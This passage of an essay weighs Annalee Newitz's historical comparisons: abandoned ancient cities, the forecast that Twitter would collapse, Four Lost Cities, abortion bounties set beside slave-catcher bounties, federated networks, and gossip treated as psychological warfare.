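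If Kuijt is right, Basta shows that a large, long-lived community can break up for social reasons, without a natural disaster. That is a possible cause for people who study the internet to look for, but they would need evidence from the internet to know whether it is present there and how strong it is. A few abandoned cities also can't show how likely abandonment is, since people still live in Rome and Damascus, which were crowded and unequal too.

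In August 2022 Newitz applied the idea to Twitter, writing in The Hypothesis that its collapse was coming. This time they had the right kind of evidence. They had watched the social networks Friendster and MySpace fail, and they pointed out that Barack Obama and Katy Perry had lost hundreds of thousands of followers after Elon Musk announced his takeover bid. By November they were calling Twitter, like the singularity, "retro-futurist" in The Hypothesis, meaning that its vision of the future had come to feel like the past. Twitter, now X, is still running four years later. It may still collapse, but Newitz set no date, so the prediction is hard to refute.

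*Four Lost Cities* makes a much larger forecast. A review in Alta quotes Newitz's conclusion that climate change and political instability suggest "a period of global urban abandonment". The book covers Çatalhöyük in Turkey, Pompeii, Angkor in Cambodia and Cahokia in North America. According to Science News' *A tour of ‘Four Lost Cities’ reveals modern ties to ancient people*, its subject is what draws people to cities and what might make them leave. The historical comparison is closer here than it is for the internet, because floods can ruin both ancient and modern cities.

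At a panel discussion summarised by MIT, moderator Thomas Levenson asked Newitz about people's tendency to dismiss the past because "this time it is different". Sometimes the present does differ in ways that matter. A modern city can import grain from another continent, which Angkor could not do, so a drought that would once have emptied a city may now only raise the price of bread. Anyone forecasting from history has to consider such differences one at a time.

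Archaeologists can also compare old and new technology without predicting anything. A column in Current World Archaeology places AI in a line of technologies that includes seal stamps, tally sticks, the abacus and clocks, all of which helped people store information or control the world around them. It counts cities as perhaps the most complex of these technologies. The comparison is meant to put AI into perspective and to find new questions about the ancient world.

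### Bounties, gossip and war

Newitz's comparisons are more persuasive when they come from recent centuries and involve the same mechanism as the modern case. *Mercenaries and subversives in the gender war* (2021) is about a Texas law that let private citizens sue anyone who helped a woman get an abortion after about six weeks of pregnancy, for $10,000 or more. Newitz compares this to the bounties that southern states offered for kidnapping Black people in free states and returning them to slavery. The cases differ enormously in violence, but in both a government uses money to get private citizens to police each other. The comparison also doesn't require Newitz to guess at the motives of people who left no records.

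The same newsletter issue mentions a *New Scientist* column on whether social media needs a health warning, the sixth column whose subject is known. Two years later, in *i prefer not to admire problems*, Newitz described an article for The Atlantic comparing federated social networks, such as Mastodon, with the debates over federalism in the early United States. A federated network consists of separately run servers that exchange messages. The people who run them must decide how much independence to give up for a common system, as the American states did.

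Newitz spent part of 2023 finishing *Stories Are Weapons* (2024), a history of psychological warfare in the United States, before writing the column about celebrity gossip as a distraction from the war in Gaza. Science Friday says the book describes how such warfare moved from battlefields into politics, and that for Newitz a story can be a weapon if it changes how people behave, in the street or in the voting booth. In December 2020, Newitz had already written in The Hypothesis that European misinformation, which people would now call fake news, set off many violent encounters with Indigenous peoples in what became Canada.

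Gossip is a strange weapon by that definition, because celebrity news can crowd out news of a war without anyone planning it, whereas an army that spreads a false rumour has a target and a purpose. Websites that rank posts by clicks will add to the effect, and so will readers who cannot bear to look at more pictures of the dead. The effect is also hard to measure, because a researcher would have to separate people who would have read about Gaza without the gossip from those who might have done something else, such as watch football.
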